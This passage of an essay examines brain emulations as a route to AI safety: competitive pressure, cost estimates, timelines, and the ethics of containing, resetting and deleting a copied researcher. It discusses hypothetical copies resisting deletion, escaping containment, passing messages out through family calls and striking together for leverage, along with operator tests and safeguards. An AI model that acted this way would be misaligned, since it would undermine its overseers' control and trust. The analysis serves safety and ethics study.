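A government could ban risky alterations, but Shulman expects international competition to weaken the ban, because an economy of emulations might double every few weeks. Suppose one country's economy doubles every four weeks, while a more careful country's grows three-quarters as fast. If they start equal, the first economy will be more than nine times the size of the second after a year.

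Operators who emulate a person because she calmly accepts deletion make resets easier, but the same trait could make war more likely. Shulman imagines a power that can destroy its enemy with a first strike but would lose 90% of its own population to retaliation. Ordinary people would see this as a disaster, but emulations who regard their own deletion as routine might accept the loss, because they could restore the population from saved states once they had new hardware.

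Some safeguards would survive competition. Short runs from a well-rested state can raise output, so even careless rivals would probably adopt them. They would be more likely to drop safeguards that bring no profit, such as outside reviewers, repeated tests and returning to an old saved state when a newer one works faster. An observer might take frequent resets as a sign that the emulations were safe, when their owners had chosen the saved state for speed.

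In his reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson questions how far emulations would need shared values and self-sacrifice. He argues that ordinary property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the same gains more cheaply. A copy could agree before her creation to start with certain resources and to end when she can no longer pay for her hardware. Minds with identical values can still coordinate badly, and detecting and removing differences in values could be expensive. He also suspects that making people perfectly loyal team members would make them worse in other ways, such as less mentally agile.

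These are good reasons to doubt that huge groups of self-sacrificing copies would take over the economy, but they do much less to reduce the worry about risky alterations. Hanson compares emulations to farmers, who have long faced starvation if their land produced too little, and whose more efficient neighbours have often outcompeted them. Emulations trading under contracts would face the same pressure, whether or not they shared values. Contracts could help if customers insisted on tested workers and courts made owners pay for damage their copies caused, but only where courts could discover what an owner had altered.

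Shulman thinks a "singleton", Bostrom's term for a single worldwide authority, could prevent such competition. He thinks emulations would probably try to create one, but that competition might make them quite inhuman before they succeeded. He therefore recommends choosing and testing the earliest emulations carefully, so that they can build such an authority while their values are still close to human ones. A worldwide authority could also enforce its founders' mistakes, so this approach makes choosing the right people even more important.

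All of this assumes that emulations cost less than their work is worth. At $40,000 an hour, they would not compete for ordinary jobs, and the careful operators' main rivals would be companies building other kinds of AI.

### Emulations against other kinds of AI

In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Wyeth hopes for a learning system that imitates a person closely enough to count as an upload. More computing power would let such a system do more, but he accepts that it would almost certainly gain less from that power than ordinary AI systems do. The extra resources needed to build a system safely are often called an alignment tax. Even if this tax meant that emulations always needed, say, ten times as much computing power for the same work, Wyeth thinks they might still do well, because people would trust them with more of the world's computers.

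Wyeth suspects, however, that the gap would widen. If other AI systems doubled their work per dollar every year and emulations did not improve, a tenfold disadvantage would grow to 320-fold after five years. He concludes that emulations need either a pause in the more dangerous kinds of AI research or a way to improve themselves without losing their values, which he considers very hard.

A commenter described the problem as a contest between two organisations. The first uses only faithful uploads, while the second builds new minds that can hold a million items in working memory instead of about seven, and no longer cares whether they resemble people. Wyeth replied that the first could still win if regulators banned reckless modifications, if emulations learned to improve themselves with almost no loss of safety, or if a small team of early emulations took some decisive action before the rival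 was ready. He expected the emulations to work out which of these to pursue.

His reply is weak as a plan for containment. A ban depends on governments, not on emulations, and an emulation that improves itself no longer matches the saved state the operators tested. For a small team of emulations to act decisively, the operators would have to give them the power over the outside world that containment is supposed to deny them. The inductive argument for keeping the records clean has a similar weakness, because it assumes the operators have no strong competitor.

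### A moonshot to upload alignment researchers

The most concrete plan for using emulations in AI safety comes from a researcher known as davidad. He discusses it in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), a dialogue with Anders Sandberg, Lisa Thiergart and the organiser, jacobjacob. The plan is to upload AI alignment researchers and run them faster, to give them more time to solve alignment before someone builds a dangerous system. Davidad presented it as the first concrete proposal he had seen that, with unlimited funding, might produce human uploads before 2040.

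In the dialogue he estimates the cost of scanning one brain.

1. The human central nervous system has a volume of about 1,400 cubic centimetres.
2. Swelling the tissue elevenfold in each direction brings the volume to about 1.9 cubic metres.
3. One microscope covers about 10,000 cubic microns a second, so the whole job takes about 1.9 × 10¹⁴ microscope-seconds.
4. Ten years is about 3 × 10⁸ seconds, so finishing in ten years takes about 600,000 microscopes.
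5. At $200,000 each, the microscopes cost about $120 billion, before research and staff.

A synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays, could image the swollen tissue much faster. He estimates that 300 X-ray stations at $10 million each could finish in ten years for about $3 billion, if engineers made the current method ten times faster.

The X-rays would show the shapes of neurons but very little of their chemistry. Proteins in a neuron's membrane turn chemical signals into electrical ones, and probably dozens of kinds behave differently. The cheap method works only if a synapse's size and a cell's shape are enough to predict which proteins are present and in what numbers. To find out, researchers would still have to label the proteins in samples from every brain area. He estimated a chance of about 70% that these proteins would block the project.

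Sandberg worried more about whether researchers would know what was wrong when a simulation failed. The fault could lie in the biological experiment, the scan or the software, or the model might lack something nobody had thought of. With so many adjustable numbers, a team could tune a bad model until it fitted the data. They discussed practising on brain organoids, small clumps of human neurons grown in a laboratory. Researchers would record an organoid's activity, scan the organoid, and check whether a simulation built from the scan reproduced the recording. But an organoid does nothing that resembles a person's behaviour, so success would not show that the method preserves a memory or a value.

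Even a successful scan might produce an emulation that could not do research. In the comments, davidad wrote that uploads made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories. jacobjacob suggested uploading a gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad just before the exam, and guessed that she might still solve the problems. Another commenter replied that a frozen copy of a great physicist would know more physics than an AI system but could not build on its own new discoveries, so it could not write the physicist's next important paper.

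A mind that cannot learn would in effect be limited to very short runs, whatever its operators wanted. It could contribute to alignment research only if other copies could split the work into pieces that need no learning, and davidad was very uncertain whether that was possible. He also thought that even an upload with working memory and learning would not be enough to save the world, which was partly why he no longer pursued uploading.

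People also disagreed about whether more time would help. One commenter thought today's researchers could probably solve alignment if they had a hundred years, assuming a solution exists. Another expected them to choose a plausible but wrong answer at the end of the century and kill everyone by acting on it. Running many copies of a few people could make a shared mistake like this more likely. At five times human speed, a century of research would take twenty calendar years, and longer if they spent a quarter of their time reading notes.

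Another objection was the cost of hardware. One commenter estimated that running a single upload about as fast as a language model talks would take 1.2 million of the graphics chips then in common use, costing about $30 billion. New designs might reduce that to $3 billion, but he thought it would still be better to put ten or even a hundred people in an office. His chip count is far higher than the earlier estimate of 10,000 to 40,000 more advanced chips. Both estimates rest on guesses about how much detail a simulation can leave out, but living researchers would be cheaper on either one.

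### The case against doing the research at all

Some people who would welcome a finished emulation still oppose research towards one. They argue that developers must learn to emulate parts of a brain before they can emulate a whole one, and that those parts could be used to build AI. Other developers could take a working model of how the cortex learns, enlarge it, train it on ordinary data and connect it to existing systems, without reproducing whatever makes a person care about others. A project that got most of the way and then stopped would have helped to build powerful AI without producing a trustworthy person.

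The argument depends on full emulation being hard, and the state of the field suggests that it is. Projects usually succeed only partially, and many kinds of partial success at emulation could be dangerous. Secrecy might prevent leaks, but a powerful method would be hard to keep secret in a project with thousands of staff and years of published groundwork. Developers could avoid studying how neurons learn, but would then end up with the frozen minds that davidad expected.

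Whether an emulation project raises or lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe can depend on how much its partial results add to that risk. Suppose, as an invented example, that a project has a 5% chance of producing emulations in time, which would lower the risk by ten percentage points. It has a 60% chance of producing only partial results, which would raise the risk by one point, and otherwise it changes nothing. On average, the project raises the risk by 0.1 points. If partial results raised the risk by only a tenth of a point, the project would instead lower it by 0.44 points on average.

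The leak might be small. AI companies already make rapid progress with little help from neuroscience, and one rough estimate is that spending $100 million on emulation research would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day. Much of the research is also mapping connections, which does not by itself reveal how the brain learns. Critics reply that neuroscience has contributed little so far because neuroscientists do not yet understand much about the brain, and that researchers close to a successful emulation would understand much more.

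The objection is therefore strongest against projects that try to discover the brain's learning rules. It is weaker against scanning and wiring maps, although a good enough map would make the learning rules easier to find. Those rules would let a contained researcher learn, but they would also be the most useful discovery for a rival to copy.

### Whether emulations could arrive in time

Schons says in Asimov Press that he took up brain emulation mainly to limit the risks of advanced AI, hoping that models built from human brains would share more human values. He is now less certain of this, given how quickly AI is developing, and emphasizes the benefits for medicine and science more.

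The likely dates support his doubts. In the same essay, Schons gives the late 2040s as an optimistic date for the first human emulation, if work on much smaller brains succeeds, and says it could easily take 20 to 50 years longer. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A company's target is weak evidence of what it will achieve, but OpenAI could miss this one by a decade and still have an automated researcher before the first emulation.

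Human emulations are therefore likely to matter for AI safety only if a long halt to AI development gives them time to arrive. If the halt also covered risky changes to emulations, it would reduce the competitive pressure on their operators to allow longer runs and do fewer tests. The operators may then be able to accept the lower output of a fairly strict regime.

That could change if the halt seemed likely to collapse. Each useful hour before the collapse would be worth more, and in the run-length model, quadrupling an hour's value doubles the best run length. The operators would have a reason to loosen the limits just when they had the least time to test what a longer run does to her. They could reduce the temptation by testing month-long runs while the halt still looked secure, and by giving someone outside the project the power to refuse anything longer.

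## Consent, deletion and the treatment of the contained mind

The run-length model includes the harm a copy might do but not any harm the operators do to the copy. If the mathematician is conscious, every Friday the operators delete someone who might prefer to go on living. How bad that is depends partly on whether the copy who wakes next Monday is the same person.

### A death or a lost week

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is Relation R, rather than personal identity. Shulman quotes Relation R as "psychological connectedness and/or continuity, with the right cause". Connectedness means direct links, such as remembering yesterday's lunch or carrying out last week's plan. Continuity is an overlapping chain of such links, which can join a woman of eighty to a girl she no longer remembers being.

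A reset breaks few of these links. Next Monday's copy has the Friday copy's childhood, friendships and opinions, and lacks only the last five days. If psychological links are all that matters, ending the Friday copy is like forgetting the evening out, except that the gap is a few days longer. The loss is greater after a year-long run, when the copy may have new ambitions and a different outlook, so Parfit's view gives operators another reason to keep runs short.

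However, the Friday copy and next Monday's copy both come from the same saved state, and the second does not continue from the first. This makes them more like siblings than like one person on two different days. Someone could agree that Relation R is what matters between earlier and later selves and still deny that it holds between these two copies.

If each copy is instead a separate person, weekly runs kill 52 people a year, and the tree of ten-minute copies kills 364 to answer one question. An argument in *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) supports this view. If somebody kills you and a twin who matches you molecule for molecule survives, you are still dead, though the twin's survival may be some consolation.

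Chalmers also gives an argument that people would survive uploading. Suppose surgeons replace 1% of a man's brain each month with circuits that work identically. He seems to survive each step, so he should survive all hundred. It is hard to see why doing this faster, or all at once, would kill him. Chalmers leans towards this view, but he is unsure enough that he would hesitate before a procedure that destroyed his brain.

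A similar argument is a problem for the separate-person view. Suppose the operators keep the Friday copy awake and undo the week's changes to her connections one at a time, until her file matches the Monday state. This looks like forgetting, which people survive. But the operators end up with the same file as if they had deleted her and loaded the Monday state. Anyone who calls only the deletion a death has to say that the intermediate steps preserve the person. Chalmers considers this the best reply to his own argument about gradual replacement.

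In *Replication Ethics*, the physicist Kent (2019) compares personal identity to fatherhood. Before genetics, people could reasonably have said that being a child's father meant only acting as one and being accepted as one. DNA then revealed a further fact that many people care about. A science of consciousness might reveal a similar fact about identity. If it did, operators who had deleted thousands of copies because they accepted Parfit's view could not bring them back.

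### What the surveys found

In 2020, the PhilPapers survey of philosophers, which Shulman cites, repeated its question about the body-copying machine, or teletransporter, and also asked about replacing a brain with a digital emulation. Carroll (2009) points out in *Who Are You?* that the teletransporter question is just "survival or death?", with no details. The table adds answers from the 22 practitioners who completed the questionnaire for *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*.

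| Question | Respondents | Survival | Death, or not survival | Other or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teletransporter, 2009 | 931 philosophers | 36.1% | 31.1% | 32.6% |
| Teletransporter, 2020 | About 1,600 philosophers | 35.2% | 40.1% | 24.8% |
| Uploading, 2020 | About 1,000 philosophers | 27.5% | 54.2% | 18.4% |
| Emulation as revival, 2025 | 22 biostasis practitioners | 73% | 23% | 5% |

The rise in "death" answers between 2009 and 2020 does not show that philosophers changed their minds, because the later survey covered many more departments and left out people who skipped the question. Among comparable departments, answers to the teletransporter question were not among the ten that shifted most. The practitioners' optimism is unsurprising, since they chose a field that depends on revival being possible. *Practitioner forecasts* also cites a survey of cryonicists, people who hope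 to be frozen and later revived, in which about half felt that an emulation would be them in the ways that matter.

People's answers depend heavily on their theory of identity. According to Chalmers, philosophers who held a psychological theory in 2009 favoured survival by 67% to 22%. Those who held a biological theory, which ties a person to a living brain or body, favoured death by 70% to 12%.

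None of these questions describes a reset. Someone who expects to survive teletransportation could still regard Friday's reset as a death, because the person who steps out of the teletransporter remembers stepping in, while the following Monday's copy remembers nothing of the week before.

### Agreeing before the scan

The mathematician agreed to weekly resets before her scan. On Parfit's view, she was deciding about her own future, like a patient who tells the doctors to continue even if she panics. But if each copy is a separate person, she was deciding for other people, and nobody can consent to another adult's death. A biological theory of identity leads to the same problem, because the original died when the operators scanned her.

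The operators could ask every copy for her own consent on Monday morning. This is better than relying on the original's signature, but fifty agreements from one saved state are little stronger than one, because the copies are likely to answer alike. A copy who refuses also can't work elsewhere, as an employee who dislikes her contract can. She can only hope that the operators will store her rather than delete her.

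Resets also let operators who dislike a copy's answer delete that copy and ask another in different words, an abuse with no close parallel among ordinary people. If each wording independently has an 80% chance of producing a refusal, the chance of at least one agreement in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The copy who agrees will not know about the refusals. To prevent this abuse, the operators would have to send every answer to someone outside the project and treat the first one as binding.

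### A refusal on Wednesday

Suppose a copy agrees on Monday to be deleted on Friday, but on Wednesday she tells the operators she no longer wants to be. She says she had expected to think of next week's copy as herself and has found that she doesn't.

Her words fit several explanations. Her values may be the same as on Monday, and she may have realized what she had always felt only as the deadline approached. She may have learned something relevant, for instance that the operators lied to her about earlier copies. Or a bad argument may have corrupted her, and she may want to protect her new aims from the reset.

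The operators can pause her without her noticing and ask a fresh copy about the refusal, as in the earlier check for value drift. The refusal is probably drift if the fresh copy is appalled by it, but not if she says she would probably feel the same within a few days.

Even if the operators establish whether an emulated person's refusal is due to value drift, they learn only whether to trust her work, not whether they may delete her. A monk who loses his faith may have drifted by his younger self's standards, but he has as much interest in staying alive as before. Volunteers in medical research can withdraw without proving that their earlier selves would approve.

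The operators can take her off the project, store her and start a fresh copy from the Monday state. A stored file can't act, so storage contains her as well as deletion would, provided nobody steals or misuses the file. The operators lose about half a week's work, worth $2 million at the forum essay's prices, and also have to pay for storage. This respects only part of her wish, because she wanted to carry on and is instead paused for an unknown time. If nobody ever restarts her, keeping the file makes little difference to her.

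### Emma and the ten wrongs

The philosophers Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that making a mind safe conflicts with treating it well. Their main example is Emma, an emulation that a fictional company called OpenMind builds around 2080 from the averaged brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The company stages false escapes to see what she will do. When she makes bad choices, it erases her memory and adjusts her. It also erases her memory regularly when she behaves well, so that she cannot form plans. It rolls her back to her most productive states, and links unwanted thoughts to stress and fear until she stops having them. Emma goes through about ten million subjective years of this last stage before any customer uses her.

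Bradley and Saad list ten ways in which creating and aligning an emulated person would probably wrong her: creating her for use, destroying copies, causing suffering, deception, brainwashing, surveillance, exploitation, confinement, stunting her abilities and denying her any political voice. They conclude that there is a strong presumption against doing so until her makers can avoid or justify all ten, though they do not claim that an ethical method is impossible. Releasing her without making her safe would not solve the problem, because she might cause a catastrophe.

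The argument doesn't require certainty that Emma is conscious. Bradley and Saad think it reasonable to put the chance that she is conscious and has morally important interests at 50% or more. They would consider it unreasonable to put the chance that her interests are comparable to a human's below 1%, and they argue that even a 1% chance would require justification. At 1%, putting 3,000 test copies through an ordeal is, in expectation, like putting 30 people through it.

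OpenMind might reply that Emma's life contains enough pleasure to make up for the harm. Bradley and Saad quote the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who says he could not justify punching a colleague by pointing out that he had once supported her pay rise. Pleasure for later copies also doesn't benefit those already deleted. OpenMind might instead say that a less scrupulous rival would otherwise win, but if every company reasons this way, they create the race they fear.

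The mathematician's operators have a better reply than OpenMind, because the mathematician existed before the project and volunteered for it. Emma could not agree to the process that formed her, and any consent she gave later would be a product of that process. The operators also chose someone who already accepted resets, whereas OpenMind had to manufacture Emma's attitudes. But consent has to be informed and lasting. Bradley and Saad add that the standard of proof should be higher when the treatment mainly benefits others, as it is for donating a kidney to a stranger.

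### What the operators do to the mathematician

Bradley and Saad say that imprisoning an innocent person is wrong however pleasant the prison, but that is too strong when the person has agreed to it. People volunteer for Antarctic winters and sealed spacecraft, and no copy of the mathematician spends more than five days in the office. However, those volunteers eventually go home, and OpenMind releases Emma once it trusts her, whereas the mathematician's operators plan never to release any copy.

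Deception is harder to avoid, because to learn how a copy would behave if she were free, the operators have to make her believe that she is. They could tell her beforehand that some of her apparent chances to escape will be staged, without saying which. Patients in drug trials similarly agree that they may get a placebo. Like frequent staged temptations, this warning would discourage escape, but the operators would not learn what she does when she feels sure that a chance is real.

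Containment compares most favorably with OpenMind's methods in how it alters memory. A reset restores the values the mathematician had as a free person, while OpenMind's training replaces Emma's values. The operators would lose this advantage if they trained a thousand copies and kept a snapshot of the one that never complained. Even without altering anyone's opinions directly, they would be starting every later copy with opinions chosen for their own convenience.

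The operators may defend deletion as protection against a dangerous mind. Bradley and Saad compare this to assassinating innocent scientists because their abilities might one day cause a disaster. They add that a company can hardly claim self-defence against a danger it knowingly created. Their objection is strongest when the copy has done nothing wrong and the operators could have stored it instead.

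### Where good treatment makes her safer

Cruelty gives a copy reasons to resist. Even a well-treated copy has a motive to escape if she thinks of deletion as death. A promise to store her instead weakens that motive, but how much depends on the conditions attached. Suppose she cares only about surviving and thinks a stored copy has a 50% chance of running again. If a failed escape means deletion, she should try only if she thinks her chance of success is above 50%. If the operators will store her whatever she does, any chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile. The promise therefore deters her most when the operators can withdraw it, but storage is then no longer a right. A decent person cares about more than survival, so the real effect would be smaller.

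Fair treatment also makes an emulated person's complaints more useful. If operators delete any copy who objects, later copies have a reason to keep quiet, even if no one tells them about the deletions, because they can guess what would happen. A copy who can safely say she has changed her mind gives the operators a warning they might otherwise miss.

Being honest with copies may also influence their decisions, though. Suppose that six of the last fifty copies asked not to be ended. A new copy needs to know this to give informed consent, because those earlier copies are the best guide to how she will feel when she is due to be ended. But knowing it may make her more likely to refuse, and perhaps ten of the next fifty will. The operators could test whether the information caused the increase by withholding it from half the copies, but those copies would then be consenting without the facts.

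Regular conversations with her family have a similar drawback. They would improve her life and might keep her values steadier, but they would also give her a way to send messages out of the office.

### Safeguards and their costs

| Safeguard | What it protects | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Storage instead of deletion | The chance to run again | About $80,000 a month for each full copy, and more files to steal |
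| Limits on hardship | Her welfare during work and tests | Less knowledge of how she behaves under strain |
| A right to stop | Consent that lasts for the whole run | Unfinished work, and copies who might use it to bargain |
| An outside advocate | Complaints that operators would prefer to ignore | Delays, and another person she might manipulate |
| Pay | A share in what she produces | Small compared with the hardware, but hard for her to spend |

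The cost of storage grows with each weekly run. At $80,000 a month each, the 52 copies from one year of weekly runs would cost $50 million a year to keep, about a quarter of what it cost to run them. Keeping 3,000 test copies would cost $240 million a month, twice the price of the tests. Since all these copies start from one saved state, the operators could store only the differences. If a week's work changed 1% of the file, this would cut the cost about a hundredfold, but nobody knows how much of the file would change. Bradley and Saad also ask what eventually happens to backups, since a company that goes bankrupt after ten years may delete them all.

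To limit hardship, the operators could cap an emulated person's working hours and avoid staging events such as a death in the family, though they would then know less about how she might react to a real death. They could also watch for brain activity that accompanies pain in humans. Bradley and Saad doubt that this monitoring would work for Emma, who spends much of her training in states no human brain enters, but it should work better for a faithful copy of one person. They also warn that a company has more reason to prevent the appearance of suffering than the suffering itself, so someone outside the company should see the readings.

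A right to stop would do little damage to safety if it meant an immediate pause followed by storage. If one copy in ten stops, on average halfway through the week, the project loses 5% of its running time. Copies who think alike might all realize that stopping together gives them power over the operators, but a strike is less dangerous than secret sabotage.

Bradley and Saad discuss a welfare officer who would defend Emma's interests inside the company, and note that the AI company Anthropic has hired someone for such a role. They think this may be necessary but is far from enough, because a company cannot give her a voice in the laws and politics that affect her. For the mathematician, the advocate should work outside the project and have the power to order a pause or storage, but not a release. A copy who manipulated the advocate could then gain at most a place in storage. The operators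 should pause the mathematician while the advocate decides, because she runs at five times human speed and would otherwise use up her whole run if the advocate took a day to think.

Paying the emulated worker would be the cheapest safeguard. A wage of $1,000 an hour would add only 2.5% to the hardware bill, and she could leave the money to her family. But Bradley and Saad point out that wages don't make an arrangement fair if the worker can't choose another job and can't easily access her money.

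Operators have little financial reason to adopt the more expensive safeguards unless mistreatment costs them money. Bradley and Saad suggest a tax calculated by multiplying two measures, how strongly a system shows signs of having moral interests and how badly its owner treats it. A faithful human emulation would score near the top on the first measure, so the tax would depend almost entirely on how she was treated. If the tax on deleting a copy equalled the cost of storing her, operators would save no money by deleting her. A tax in one country might move the work to another, and Bradley and Saad warn that such rules could drive users to black markets.
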